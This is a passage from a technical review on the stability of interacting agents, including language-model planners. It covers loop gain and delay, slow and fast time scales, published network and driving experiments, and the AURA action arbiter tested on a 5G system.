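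The buying agent that checks the shelf every morning has *d* = 2, because a delivery takes three days and the agent decides twice more before it arrives. Ordering the whole shortage means *k* = 1, which is above the limit of 0.618. The table compares this with ordering half or a quarter of the shortage. The shelf is 100 items short on each of the first three days. As before, the numbers exclude ordinary sales, so a negative order means ordering less than the shop usually sells in a day.

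| Day | *k* = 1 | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| 5 | +100 | 0 | −50 |
| 7 | +200 | +75 | −6 |
| 9 | −100 | +50 | +13 |
| 11 | −400 | −25 | +13 |
| 13 | 0 | −56 | +6 |
| 15 | +700 | −19 | 0 |

With *k* = 1, the surplus on day 7 is twice the original shortage, and the swings keep growing. With *k* = 0.5, the loop is stable, but the shelf is still 56 items short on day 13. The most cautious agent brings the shelf to the right stock level soonest, so a team that wants the loop to settle quickly should keep *k* well below the stability limit.

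Acting more often can make a stable agent unstable. If the agent that orders half the shortage checks the shelf twice a day instead of once, it makes five further decisions before a delivery arrives. That makes *d* = 5, which limits *k* to 0.285, so *k* = 0.5 is too large. If the agent checks only on Mondays, every delivery arrives before the next check, and it can safely order the whole shortage. It could also keep checking daily if it subtracted the goods already on their way from the shortage, because it would then order the missing 100 items only once.

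Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's two controllers each acted once more before they could observe an effect, so they would have *d* = 1. If their loop had the form above, the delay would reduce the largest safe correction from 2 to 1.

Delay is less likely to destabilize a quantity that returns to its resting value by itself. Suppose that, without any agent, *x* loses 30 percent of its deviation at every step, so that with the agent *x*(*t*+1) = 0.7 · *x*(*t*) − *k* · *x*(*t*−*d*). Then the loop settles for any correction *k* smaller than 0.3, however long the delay. *Stability of a delay difference system* (2006) gives the general condition that the absolute values of the two coefficients add up to less than 1. Like the small-gain theorem, this condition is sufficient but not necessary.

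### What carries over to language models

These formulas assume that an agent always responds to the same input in the same way. But a language model's response is partly random, can change sharply when the input barely changes, and depends on what else is in its context.

Some randomness is easy to include. Suppose each trip round the loop multiplies the deviation by *k* and then adds an error of at most *D*. After *n* trips,

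|*e*ₙ| ≤ |*k*|ⁿ · |*e*₀| + *D* / (1 − |*k*|).

If the size of *k* is below 1, the first term fades but the second doesn't, so the loop keeps moving within a band. With errors of up to 10 units, the band extends 20 units either way for *k* = 0.5 and 200 units for *k* = 0.95.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* proposes a general version of this calculation, called input-to-state stability. If the loop would be stable with ideal settings, and the error in a model's chosen settings is bounded, then the remaining deviation is bounded too. A bound on the error is hard to justify, because a model that usually misjudges an order by 10 items may one day confuse items with boxes. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* acknowledges that its bounds may be hard to verify for language models. The paper also doesn't cover misread instructions that change an agent's goals or how it adapts.

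The gain may also vary from one call to the next, and then the average gain is misleading. Suppose the model reacts weakly half the time, multiplying the deviation by 0.5, and strongly the other half, multiplying it by 1.6. One weak and one strong reaction together multiply the deviation by 0.8, so it dies out in a typical long run, even though the average factor, 1.05, is above 1. The average deviation over many runs still grows, because a few runs have unusually many strong reactions. Whether such a loop is acceptable depends on how much damage those rare runs can do.

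A team could estimate an agent's gain by saving its memory and inputs at one moment, running it repeatedly from that point, then repeating the runs with one number changed slightly. Dividing the change in the average action by the change in that number gives an estimate of the gain. Multiplying the estimates for every step of the loop, including those outside the software, gives an estimate of the loop gain.

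A larger change in stock lets the team estimate the gain from fewer runs, but it may not show how the agent responds to small changes. Suppose the buying agent's orders vary with a standard deviation of 20 items even when the input is identical. To estimate the gain with a standard error of 0.1, the team needs about 800 runs at each stock level if it changes the stock by 10 items, but only 8 if it changes the stock by 100.

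Even a precise estimate of the gain can be useless when an agent's rule has a threshold. The cash-flow agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, so a 1 percent increase has no effect on a $9,000 order but stops a $9,950 order until the chief financial officer approves it. Tests around $9,000 would give a gain of zero, even though a larger disturbance could still set off the whole escalation between the two agents.

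The saved context also limits what the test can show. In the same example, the inventory agent first responded to delays by marking orders "critical" and only later began to split them. A test using context from the first day would not have measured the splitting. The team would need to repeat the test with contexts from different stages of an exchange, and may not know in advance which stages matter.

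*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* outlines a related test for a single agent on programming tasks. The researchers have not run it. The test would shuffle the order of retrieved information or multiply numbers in tool outputs by random factors, with standard deviations of 1, 5 and 10 percent. It would run each task 50 times with the disturbance and 50 times without, to help separate the disturbance's effect from the model's ordinary randomness. It would measure how often the final output differs, but calculating a loop gain requires measuring how much it differs.

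### Control lag

The same paper argues that the harness, the software around the model, sets one of the delays in the loop. The paper calls this delay control lag and defines it as the number of steps between the harness detecting an anomaly, such as a failed tool call or an empty result, and a corrective signal reaching the model. During those steps the model keeps acting on faulty information. A better model may cause fewer anomalies, but according to the paper it can't shorten the lag, because it receives only what the harness passes on.

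Loop delay, unlike control lag, starts with an action and includes the time its effect takes in the outside world. But slow error reporting can add to loop delay. If it raised the delay from *d* = 1 to *d* = 2, the largest safe correction would fall from 1 to 0.618.

The researchers support their wider argument about harnesses with an experiment on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses. The minimal harness had no error recovery, the second added retries and clearer error messages, and the full harness added checks after every step and could return to an earlier state. Moving from the minimal to the full harness raised each model's success rate by 8.5 to 13 percentage points. Within the same harness, the best and worst models differed by only 2.5 to 5 points.

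This is decent evidence that the harness matters for these tasks, though the comparison favours that result because it used models with nearly equal scores and harnesses that differed widely. It is much weaker evidence that the harness sets control lag. The harnesses also differed in their tools and in how they shortened the context, and control lag was not estimated in these runs. The paper describes the minimal harness as having a high lag and the full one as having a low lag based on their design.

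This also depends on measuring delay in steps. A model that reasons for a minute before each action delays a correction by more seconds than one that answers immediately, even if both receive it one step later. The harness can also make the delay longer in seconds. The full harness should report errors after fewer steps, but all three models took longer in total with it than with the second harness. Kimi K2.6 needed 20.7 hours instead of 11.0. For another agent that acts on the same system every second, a correction after one long step may arrive later than one after three short steps.

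## Keeping slow models and fast models apart in time

A language model that needs seconds or minutes for each decision often works alongside a program that acts many times a second. Usually, a simple controller makes the fast decisions and the model sets the controller's targets or limits, but a feedback loop still connects the two. *Hybrid AI for AI-Native RAN Control* (Aroua, Arouk and Alizadeh, 2026) describes both directions of this loop in mobile networks: slow decisions constrain the fast controllers, and measurements from the fast controllers are used to monitor and retrain the slow policies.

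Time-scale separation means making one loop fast enough to settle before the slower one acts again. The slow agent can then treat the fast one as if it carried out every instruction immediately. Whether this works depends on what the slow agent reads and when it reads it.

### How slow and fast agents mislead each other

A slow agent can mistake a passing state for a lasting one. Suppose the shop's pricing agent cuts the price of a kettle for two hours on Monday morning, and the buying agent counts sales during those two hours. It finds that demand has doubled and orders twice the usual amount for the week. The kettles arrive on Thursday, three days after the price returned to normal. The buying agent could average sales over the previous week instead, but its figures would then be three or four days old on average, which adds delay to the loop.

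A fast controller can also hide a lasting change from a slower one. *From Reactive to Agentic Resilience* (Chatzimiltis, Boloursaz Mashhadi and colleagues, 2026) studies signalling storms, in which so many phones try to connect to a mobile network that requests arrive faster than the servers can process them. A fast loop adds servers to keep the queue short, so a slow agent that judged the situation by the queue would notice the storm late. The researchers therefore label each measurement in the slow agent's input as leading or lagging. New requests and retries are leading, because they rise as soon as a storm begins, while the queue is lagging.

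Instructions can also be out of date when they arrive. *Bridging Large-Model Reasoning and Real-Time Control via Agentic Fast-Slow Planning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model in the cloud decides when a simulated car should move left or right. Each decision took 4.13 seconds on average. In that time, a car moving at 4.2 metres per second, the speed used in the driving tests, covers about 17 metres, and the controller that steers it acts 41 times. The controller plans 3 seconds ahead, so by the time the instruction arrives, the car has passed the whole stretch of road the controller was planning for when the model started on its decision.

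### Learning from a fast policy that has changed

A slow agent that learns from experience has a further problem, best known from hierarchical reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose them, to favour those that bring more reward. In the hierarchical version, an upper level issues an instruction every so many steps, and a lower level learns to carry it out.

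Suppose the upper level instructs a walking robot to move two metres north. The lower level has barely learned to walk, and the robot ends up one metre to the east. The upper level records that this instruction leads one metre east and brings little reward. After more training, the lower level would carry out the instruction perfectly, but the old record still links it to little reward.

For a single step, the upper level faces these probabilities:

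P(*s*′ | *s*, *g*) = Σₐ π(*a* | *s*, *g*) · T(*s*′ | *s*, *a*).

Here *s* is the robot's current state, *s*′ its next one and *g* the instruction. The lower level chooses action *a* with probability π, and T describes how the physical world responds. T stays the same throughout training, but π changes with every update of the lower level, so the upper level learns about an environment whose rules keep changing. Lu and colleagues describe the same non-stationarity between network programs, but here it arises between two levels of one system.

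If the upper level acts once every ten steps, it collects only a tenth as many records as the lower level does. Throwing away its old records would therefore leave it with too few.

Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, keep the old records but change the instruction in each one. Their method compares several candidate instructions, including the original and one that matches where the robot went. It picks the candidate that makes the recorded actions most likely under the current lower level, which is the *g* with the largest sum of log π(*a* | *s*, *g*) over those steps. In the example, "two metres north" becomes "one metre east". In the corrected record, an instruction to go one metre east moves the robot one metre east and brings little reward, which is also true of the trained robot. The correction is approximate because even the best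 candidate may not reproduce the old actions.

A language model with frozen weights doesn't train in this way, but its memory can still go out of date. A planner might keep a note that a budget of 1,200 servers cleared the queue, and the note becomes misleading once someone replaces the program that assigns the jobs. Relabelling is harder here because it needs the probability of each recorded action under other instructions. A team can get these probabilities from a rule-based program by replaying it on old data, but may not be able to get them from a commercial model. It is easier to store the fast program's version with every note and distrust notes from earlier versions.

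*Agentic AI-RAN* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards against a related mistake, attributing the delayed harm of an earlier action to a recent one. The system stores an action in long-term memory as a success only after it has observed the predicted effect over a set period, and it keeps a list of actions whose effects are still pending. These measures wouldn't prevent a correct record from becoming wrong when a fast controller changes later.

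### Slower decisions and fresher readings

A small calculation separates the effect of the slow agent's period from the effect of its readings. Suppose a planner sets a target for the number of running servers, and a fast program starts or stops servers to reach it. At every tick of a clock, the fast program closes 20 percent of the gap. The planner revises the target every *N* ticks, and in that time the fast program closes the share

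*p* = 1 − 0.8ᴺ

of the gap. This is 20 percent for *N* = 1 and 89 percent for *N* = 10. At each decision, the planner reads how many servers too many are running and lowers the target by 1.1 times that number.

Let *x*ₙ be the surplus of running servers at the planner's decision number *n*, and *r*ₙ the amount by which the new target is too high. One period later, the surplus is

*x*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *p*) · *x*ₙ + *p* · *r*ₙ.

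If the planner reads the state after the fast program has responded to the last target, it sets *r*ₙ = *r*ₙ₋₁ − 1.1 · *x*ₙ. If it uses a reading from before that response, for example because the model needs a whole period to reply, it sets *r*ₙ = *r*ₙ₋₁ − 1.1 · *x*ₙ₋₁. Eliminating *r* gives

fresh reading: *x*ₙ₊₁ = (2 − 2.1*p*) · *x*ₙ − (1 − *p*) · *x*ₙ₋₁

stale reading: *x*ₙ₊₁ = (2 − *p*) · *x*ₙ − (1 + 0.1*p*) · *x*ₙ₋₁.

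Both equations describe swings for the periods used here. With each decision, the size of the swings is multiplied by the square root of the last bracket.

| *N* | Share closed, *p* | Factor per decision, stale reading | Factor per decision, fresh reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.04 | 0.33 |

With a stale reading the swings grow, and they grow faster per decision when the planner acts less often. The fast program has more time to carry out each mistaken instruction before the next one arrives. Suppose demand suddenly drops, so that the target and the number of running servers are both 100 too high. For *N* = 10, the surplus develops like this:

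| Tick | Fresh reading | Stale reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 100 |
| 20 | −11 | 2 |
| 30 | −2 | −107 |
| 40 | 1 | −120 |
| 50 | 0 | −17 |
| 60 | 0 | 112 |
| 70 | 0 | 143 |

At tick 20, the stale planner's first correction has worked almost perfectly. But the planner has already issued a second correction of the same size, based on the surplus it read at tick 10.

No period is long enough to fix this. As *N* grows, the factor for the stale reading rises towards √1.1, or about 1.05. Once the fast program settles completely within each period, only the planner's own correction remains. By the delay formula from the previous section, the limit on that correction is 2 with a fresh reading but 1 with a reading that is one decision old, so a correction of 1.1 is stable with the fresh reading and unstable with the stale one.

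If fresher readings aren't available, the planner can correct less. With a correction of 0.5 instead of 1.1, swings in the stale loop with *N* = 10 shrink to 0.74 of their previous size at each decision. This is safe but slow, since removing 99 percent of a disturbance takes about 156 ticks.

With fresh readings, both periods in the table need about 41 ticks to do so. The factor per decision is the square root of 0.8ᴺ, or 0.894 per tick for any *N*. But the planner makes 41 decisions at *N* = 1 and only about 4 at *N* = 10. If every decision is a paid call to a language model, the slower planner costs about a tenth as much for the same result. This no longer holds for periods longer than about 27 ticks, when the loop mostly waits for the planner.

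### What the theory requires

Singular perturbation theory is the branch of mathematics that justifies treating a fast process as already settled. It starts with a slow quantity *s* and a fast quantity *z*:

d*s*/d*t* = *F*(*s*, *z*) and ε · d*z*/d*t* = *G*(*s*, *z*).

Because ε is small, *z* changes quickly. Holding *s* fixed gives the value *h*(*s*) at which *z* settles. Substituting that value into the slow equation gives d*s*/d*t* = *F*(*s*, *h*(*s*)). The perturbation is called singular because setting ε to zero turns the second differential equation into an algebraic one, *G*(*s*, *z*) = 0.

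The simplified equation is a reliable guide to stability under four conditions. For every fixed *s*, the fast quantity must settle at *h*(*s*) from any state in which it is likely to start. The slow equation must be stable when *h*(*s*) replaces *z*. The functions must be smooth, so that a small change in *s* changes the settled value only slightly. Finally, ε must be small enough, which in the server example means *N* must be large enough.

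The data-centre planner whose budget ran away meets the first condition, because its fast program settles within seconds for any fixed budget. But the budget still runs away, because the loop gain of 1.125 doesn't depend on how long the planner waits between decisions. Separation prevents problems caused by the slow loop acting before the fast loop has settled, but it doesn't correct instability in the slow loop itself.

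Other agents fail the first condition. If two fast agents are in a limit cycle, they never settle, so the slow agent can read at best an average of their values. An approval threshold, such as the cash-flow agent's $10,000, violates the smoothness condition.

A related theory covers agents that learn. Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed pairs of learning rules by means of a singular differential equation of this kind. Both rules update at every step, but with different step sizes:

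*z*ₙ₊₁ = *z*ₙ + *a*ₙ · (*G*(*s*ₙ, *z*ₙ) + noise)

*s*ₙ₊₁ = *s*ₙ + *b*ₙ · (*F*(*s*ₙ, *z*ₙ) + noise).

The slow rule's step size *b*ₙ must shrink faster than the fast rule's *a*ₙ, so that the ratio *b*ₙ/*a*ₙ goes to zero. With *a*ₙ = 1/*n*^0.6 and *b*ₙ = 1/*n*, for example, the slow rule's steps are 16 times smaller than the fast rule's after a thousand updates and 250 times smaller after a million. Each set of step sizes must add up to infinity, so that learning never stalls, and their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the noise averages out. The noise must average zero given everything that happened before, and the learned values must stay bounded. As before, the fast rule must settle when *s* is held fixed at any value, and the slow rule must settle once the fast one has. Under these conditions, both rules converge.

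Actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning use this separation. The critic estimates how much reward the current policy brings, and the actor adjusts the policy to increase the estimated reward. *Actor critic algorithms for hierarchical Markov decision processes* describes updating the value estimates on a faster time scale than the policy. The policy then changes slowly enough for the estimates to keep up. Someone training a slow and a fast agent together could use the same approach to counter non-stationarity, provided the fast agent learns much faster than the slow one.

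These theorems describe what happens eventually. *Convergence Rate of Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Konda and Tsitsiklis, 2004) studies how quickly the simplest version, with linear updates, converges, and *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Vidyasagar, 2026) reanalyses Borkar's algorithm with a different method. By contrast, a deployed language model that acts once a minute above a controller that acts every second has a timescale ratio of 60 that doesn't grow with time, and the model's weights may not change at all. The theory suggests which conditions to check, but it can't guarantee that a ratio of 60 is enough.

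### Four designs with separate speeds

Engineers nested slow controllers above fast ones long before language models. *No "Power" Struggles* (Raghavendra, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2008) did so to manage the electricity that data centres use. It connected five kinds of power controller that companies already sold separately, so that each slower controller works through a faster one. The designs by He, Chatzimiltis, Chen and their colleagues put a language model at the slow end.

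| Design | Tiers and how often they act | What passes down | What passes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues | placement of virtual machines every 500 time units, power budget of a group of servers every 50, of an enclosure every 25, of one server every 5, processor speed every 1 | power budgets, target for how busy a processor should be | power use, corrected processor load, broken budgets |
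| He and colleagues | language model about once a minute, learned controllers every 10 ms to 1 s | capacity budgets, choice of active controllers | summaries of performance |
| Chatzimiltis and colleagues | orchestrator when an operator gives an instruction, agent at each site about every 8 or 28 s, rule-based loop every 10 ms to 1 s | one shared policy with limits, weights and reserves | recent requests, retries and queue length |
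| Chen and colleagues | language model with about 4 s per decision, path planner, steering controller every 0.1 s | "left", "right" or "keep" and a driving style, then a path | list of objects with their distance and direction |

In the 2008 design by Raghavendra and colleagues, no two controllers change the same setting. Commercial controllers that limit a server's power do so by slowing its processor. But a second, faster controller also adjusts the processor's speed to match its load, so each can overwrite the other. In the 2008 design, the power controller changes only the faster controller's load target. If a server uses too much power, the target rises from 75 to, say, 85 percent busy. The faster controller then detects that the processor is less busy than the target and lowers its speed, which reduces the power. It handles the new target much as it would a change in workload.

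Their slowest controller shows that a long period doesn't protect against a misleading reading. It packs virtual machines onto fewer servers and switches the empty ones off. When a power limit slows a server, the drop in completed work can register as spare capacity. The controller then moves more virtual machines there, the server needs more power, and the limit slows it further. In the commercial products, placement took minutes to hours and the power controller on a single server acted within seconds, but the researchers still expected a vicious circle if the two weren't coordinated.

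Their remedy is to have the placement controller convert every load to its full-speed equivalent before it compares servers. For example, a processor that is 90 percent busy at 533 MHz would be only about 48 percent busy at its full speed of 1 GHz. The controller also receives the power budgets as constraints and packs less aggressively after reports of exceeded budgets.

The newer designs also try to give instructions that stay useful if they arrive late. The model used by He and colleagues sends budgets, and the fast controllers can react freely within them. In the driving system, the model's directives only raise or lower the path planner's scores for some paths. If the car has already passed the gap that the model's "left" referred to, the planner can still choose a path that avoids the obstacle.

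Chatzimiltis and colleagues attach a time to some instructions. Before a football match ends, the slow agent finds the event in a calendar, estimates the crowd and writes into the shared policy how many servers to hold ready and when. The fast loop then works out when to start them. This lets an agent that takes 23 seconds to decide trigger an action at the right second, as long as it decides early enough.

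None of the fast loops waits for its language model. If the model doesn't reply in time, He and colleagues' fast controllers continue with the last plan that passed their checks. Chatzimiltis and colleagues' fast loop reads a complete copy of the shared policy at every step and can fall back on a rule-based controller if the agent fails. However, a fast loop may keep following a policy that no longer fits. An expiry time on each instruction would limit this, but someone has to choose it, and if it is too short, the fast loop will lose the slow agent's guidance whenever the agent takes long to reply.

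### Results of the tests

All four groups relied mainly on simulations. Raghavendra and colleagues used recorded loads from 180 servers at nine companies. On one type of server, their coordinated controllers used 64 percent less power than no power management did. The servers did 3 percent less work, and the rate of power budget violations was 5 percent. When the same five kinds of controller worked independently, the servers lost 12 percent of their work and the violation rate was 7 percent. The researchers also ran two uncoordinated controllers on a real server, which overheated under sustained high load. Both were fast controllers that change the processor's speed, so the overheating is stronger evidence against letting controllers share a setting than it is about how slow and fast agents interact.

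He and colleagues simulated 12 radio cells with 20 active users. They compared the fast controllers alone with the same controllers under a language model that revised the capacity budgets of three services:

| Service | Capacity used, without and with the model | Slowest 1 percent of data packets took at least |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile broadband | 68%, 61% | 18.0 ms, 15.0 ms |
| Connections that need short delays | 55%, 50% | 9.5 ms, 7.8 ms |
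| Large numbers of simple devices | 42%, 39% | 35.0 ms, 30.0 ms |

The fast controllers stayed the same, so the improvement must come from the added layer. It is less clear that the language model is responsible, because the comparison did not include a simple rule that adjusts the budgets once a minute in the model's place. Each run lasted only 600 seconds, so a model that acts about once a minute makes around ten decisions, which is too few to reveal an oscillation that builds up slowly.

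Chen and colleagues drove a simulated car past seven obstacles on three versions of a map, ten times each. Averaged over the three maps, the car finished about 12 percent sooner with the language model than with the steering controller alone, and its largest sideways deviation fell by about 45 percent, from roughly 6.3 to 3.5 metres. They report only successful runs and don't say how many of the new system's runs failed. An instruction that came too late would most likely show up among the failures.

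Chatzimiltis and colleagues simulated an attack by hijacked devices followed by the crowd from a stadium, which sent about 279 connection requests per second. Their system had up to 16 servers and needed 13 of them for the crowd. They scored each controller by how well service held up and how quickly it recovered:

| Controller | Score |
|---|---|
| All 16 servers always on | 99.2% |
| Slow agent with GPT-5.4-Mini | 90.3% |
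| Slow agent with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 86.4% |
| Fixed rules on two time scales | 71.0% |
| Fast loop alone | 68.4% |

With the agents, the system ran about four servers on average and still connected 99.7 percent of legitimate users during the event. The fast loop alone connected at most 40 percent. The rule-based controller in the table also has a slow and a fast part, so the agents' advantage doesn't come from separating the two speeds. The researchers attribute it to anticipation, because the agents could read the calendar and the rules could not. A rule that read expected attendance from a calendar might have closed much of the gap, although the agents had to estimate attendance from little more than the match name and the stadium.

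### Whether separation itself has been tested

A direct test would keep the agents and their information fixed, change only the slow agent's period, and look for oscillations. None of the three language-model designs was tested this way. Raghavendra and colleagues varied the controllers' intervals, among other settings, but their comparison of coordinated and independent controllers is about what the controllers share with each other.

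The closest comparison in the newer work comes from Chatzimiltis and colleagues, who made it for another purpose. They ran GPT-5.4-Mini as the slow agent with and without its reasoning mode. Each cycle consists of a 5-second wait plus the model's decision time, so reasoning lengthened the cycle from about 11 to about 28 seconds. With reasoning, the score for the stadium crowd rose from 91 to 97 percent, while the score for the attack barely changed, from 84 to 83 percent. The share of attacking devices that the system filtered out fell from 84 to 33 percent, although this figure varied widely between runs. The slower agent was better at a task it could prepare for and perhaps worse at one it had to react to. But reasoning changes the quality of decisions as well as their timing, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

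It is also doubtful that this system is separated in the way the theory requires. The fast loop acts at least once a second, much more often than the agent. But it starts servers one at a time, and in one experiment the researchers tried start-up times of up to 10 seconds per server. At 5 seconds each, going from 1 server to 13 takes a minute, or more than seven of the agent's 8-second cycles. The agent would then repeatedly read the fast loop's half-finished response, like the planner with *N* = 1. The design avoids some of this danger because the agent commits the reserve for an event only once and bases its verdict on arrivals rather than on the queue.

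A team should therefore base the slow agent's period on how long the fast loop takes to settle, rather than on how often the fast loop acts. The team can measure the settling time by changing the target once, holding it there and recording how long the response takes. A fast program that closes 20 percent of the remaining gap per tick takes 14 ticks to complete 95 percent of its response. After changing the target, the slow agent should also ignore readings taken before the settling time has passed, so each reading needs a timestamp.

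### The cost of waiting

A longer period delays the response to real changes as well as false ones. In the server example, if demand drops one tick after a planner with a period of 60 ticks runs, the surplus remains untouched for the next 59 ticks. A planner with a period of 10 would have removed 99 percent of it by then.

In the storm experiments, too, the agent using Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite declared the attack 8 seconds after it began, while the agent using GPT-5.4-Mini in reasoning mode took 29 seconds. A phone that isn't connected within a second tries again, up to five times, so an overloaded network can face nearly five times the original number of requests. A slower response has to handle more of this extra load.

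Acting faster doesn't always help either. Chatzimiltis and colleagues prove that if a crowd arrives all at once, exceeds the capacity of the running servers and new servers take time to start, a controller that only reacts can't prevent a queue, whatever its settings. The preparation has to begin at least

(servers needed − servers running) · start-up time per server

before the crowd arrives. For 13 servers instead of 1, at 2 seconds each, that is 24 seconds. In their simulations, even the fast loop connected only about 15 percent of users in such a surge once the start-up time reached 2 seconds. When the crowd built up over 30 seconds, a fast loop that strongly favoured service over cost still connected 88 percent at a start-up time of 5 seconds.

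This suggests dividing the work by how much warning an event gives. A slow model can prepare for a football match, a delivery or a planned sale, while a fast rule has to handle whatever arrives without notice, even if crudely. Chatzimiltis and colleagues' design includes a memory that lets the fast loop recognise a repeat of an earlier attack and start filtering before the agent has decided, but they switched this memory off in all their experiments.

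The slow model may also lack the information it needs, however often it acts. In another experiment, the servers shared their computing power with other programs and slowed down as more of them became busy. The agent could not observe this, so it reserved the same 13 servers as before. Those servers handled fewer requests than it had planned for, and the score fell from 98 to 76 percent.

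## Arbitrating actions before they take effect

A team that controls every agent can slow one down or weaken its responses. When the agents come from several vendors, the team may not be able to do either, and may not know how the agents decide. An arbiter accepts or rejects each proposed action before it reaches the shared state, so it only needs to know what the action would change. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang built an arbiter called AURA for the two conflicting programs in their test network. AURA is for agents that join or change while the network is running, whereas profiling before deployment assumes a known set of applications.

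### How AURA checks a proposal

The base station in the test network has 51 resource blocks, the units of radio capacity it shares out. It serves two groups of users, called slices. The protected slice carries data that must arrive quickly and starts with a quota of 22 blocks. The second slice carries data that needs high throughput and starts with a quota of 18. If the quotas add up to more than a cap, initially 48 blocks, the base station shrinks both in proportion.

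Two rule-based agents act on these numbers every 5 seconds. The latency agent requests 2 more blocks for the protected slice if that slice's data takes longer than 18 milliseconds to arrive, and 2 more for the second slice if that slice receives less than 8 megabits per second. When both slices comfortably meet their targets, the latency agent moves the quotas back towards their normal values. The energy agent requests a 2-block cut in the cap if less than 72 percent of the capped capacity is in use, and a 2-block increase if more than 92 percent is.

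Without an arbiter, these changes take effect immediately. With AURA, an agent submits a proposal that states the change, its priority class and how long the proposal remains valid. AURA applies four rules:

1. **Invariants.** After the change, the quotas must not add up to more than the cap, the cap must not exceed 51 blocks, and the protected slice must keep a minimum quota.
2. **Dwell time.** At least 8 seconds must have passed since the last accepted change to the same quantity.
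3. **Deadband.** The change must be at least 1 block.
4. **Priority.** If proposals that arrive together conflict, restoring the latency target comes before throughput, and throughput comes before saving energy.

If AURA rejects a proposal, it tells the agent which condition failed, and the agent can try again after taking a new reading.

AURA stores only the current state, the time each quantity last changed, and the invariants. It therefore treats a language model and a rule-based program alike, but it relies on both to declare the effects of their actions correctly. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest a later extension that would compare declared effects with observed ones.

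Each rule addresses a different fault. In the data centre from the earlier example, an invariant could cap the budget at a fixed limit, but the budget would still climb to that limit. A deadband stops agents from endlessly exchanging tiny corrections. Dwell time prevents an agent from repeating a correction before it can observe the effect of the last one.

### Why the dwell time must exceed the loop delay

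Suppose the shop puts an arbiter with a three-day dwell time between its buying agent and the suppliers. The arbiter accepts Monday's order for the 100 missing items and rejects the repeat orders on Tuesday and Wednesday. The delivery arrives on Thursday and fills the shelf. A dwell time of one day would let all three orders through.

The delay in the network consists of a 5-second measurement period, an estimated 1 second for collecting the readings, and about 0.27 seconds for a new quota to reach the base station. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give the total as about 7 seconds. If a quota changes at second 0, the agent's decision at second 5 still relies partly on measurements from before the change. By second 10, all its measurements come from after the change. A dwell time of 8 seconds blocks a new change at second 5 and allows one at second 10, so each quantity changes at most once every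 10 seconds.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang state two propositions about this system. The first describes the agents without an arbiter. Let *q* be the protected slice's quota and *C* the cap. Let *L*(*C*) be the smallest quota that meets the latency target under a given cap, and *E*(*q*) the largest cap that keeps the capacity busy enough for a given quota. The loop gain is the absolute value of the product of their slopes:

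*g* = |*L*′ · *E*′|.

According to the proposition, if *g* is above 1 and both agents act on delayed readings, the balance point between them is unstable and the system enters a limit cycle. The cycle has an amplitude of at least

δ · ⌈τ / *T*⌉,

where δ is the step size, τ the loop delay and *T* the action period, and the brackets mean rounding up. An agent that can't yet observe its first step takes another in the same direction. With steps of 2 blocks, a delay of 7 seconds and a period of 5 seconds, the minimum is 2 · 2 = 4 blocks.

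Under the second proposition, agents using AURA make only a finite number of accepted changes and end in a state that satisfies the invariants, provided that the dwell time exceeds the loop delay and the deadband doesn't exceed the agents' step sizes. According to the proof sketch, these conditions ensure that every accepted change is based on a reading that includes the previous change to the same quantity, and each change improves the most important unmet target without harming a more important one that is already met. There are only finitely many combinations of quotas and cap, so the improvements must end. The final state may not be a good one, and the argument doesn't cover traffic that keeps changing.

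The dwell time doesn't prevent indirect conflicts, because it applies to each quantity separately and the two agents mainly change different quantities. The energy agent can lower the cap at second 0, and the latency agent can still raise a quota at second 5, using measurements that partly predate the new cap. A stricter rule would start the wait for both quantities whenever either one changes, but then the team would have to know which quantities are connected.

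### The test on a 5G system

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang ran a 5G system on one server, with a simulated radio link and two software phones, one in each slice. The open-source software acknowledged commands to change the slices without carrying them out, so they wrote the missing part. They then confirmed that raising one phone's quota from 13 to 38 blocks increased its data rate from 17.0 to 43.1 megabits per second.

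Each run lasted 360 seconds. Both phones started with 15 megabits per second of traffic. After a minute, the load on the protected slice rose to 22 megabits per second for 90 seconds and returned to 15 for 60 seconds, then repeated this cycle once. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang tested four regimes, five times each. The table gives average swings in resource blocks, excluding the first 40 seconds, and the share of measurement periods in which each slice missed its target.

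| Regime | Swing of protected slice's quota | Swing of cap | Protected slice too slow | Second slice below 8 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values, no agents | 0 | 0 | 82.8% | 0.6% |
| Latency agent alone | 19.0 | 0 | 81.7% | 55.0% |
| Both agents, no arbiter | 10.4 | 8.4 | 84.5% | 40.2% |
| Both agents with AURA | 1.4 | 0.4 | 92.9% | 0.3% |

AURA nearly eliminated the swings and the second slice's shortages, but the protected slice missed its target more often under arbitration than in any other regime. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang attribute the high miss rates in all four regimes to the simulated radio, whose delay often exceeded 18 milliseconds regardless of what the agents did.

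To investigate the difference, they also ran the network without agents at the values where AURA settled, with quotas of 26 and 18 blocks and a cap of 44. The protected slice then missed its target 87.0 percent of the time. This leaves about 6 percentage points unexplained. They suggest the gap may come from side effects of the running agents, such as repeatedly applying new settings. Each regime had only five runs, and the results overlap somewhat.

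### Whether the figures support the claims

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang conclude that the agents together cause harm that neither causes alone, but their figures support a weaker conclusion.

The latency agent starved the second slice more often when it ran alone (55.0 percent) than when it ran with the energy agent (40.2 percent), so the slice's shortages are not evidence of harmful interaction. The quota also swung more widely when the latency agent ran alone. The cap stayed still, but only the energy agent could have moved it. The paper states that the swing disappears when either agent runs alone, but the researchers never ran the energy agent by itself.

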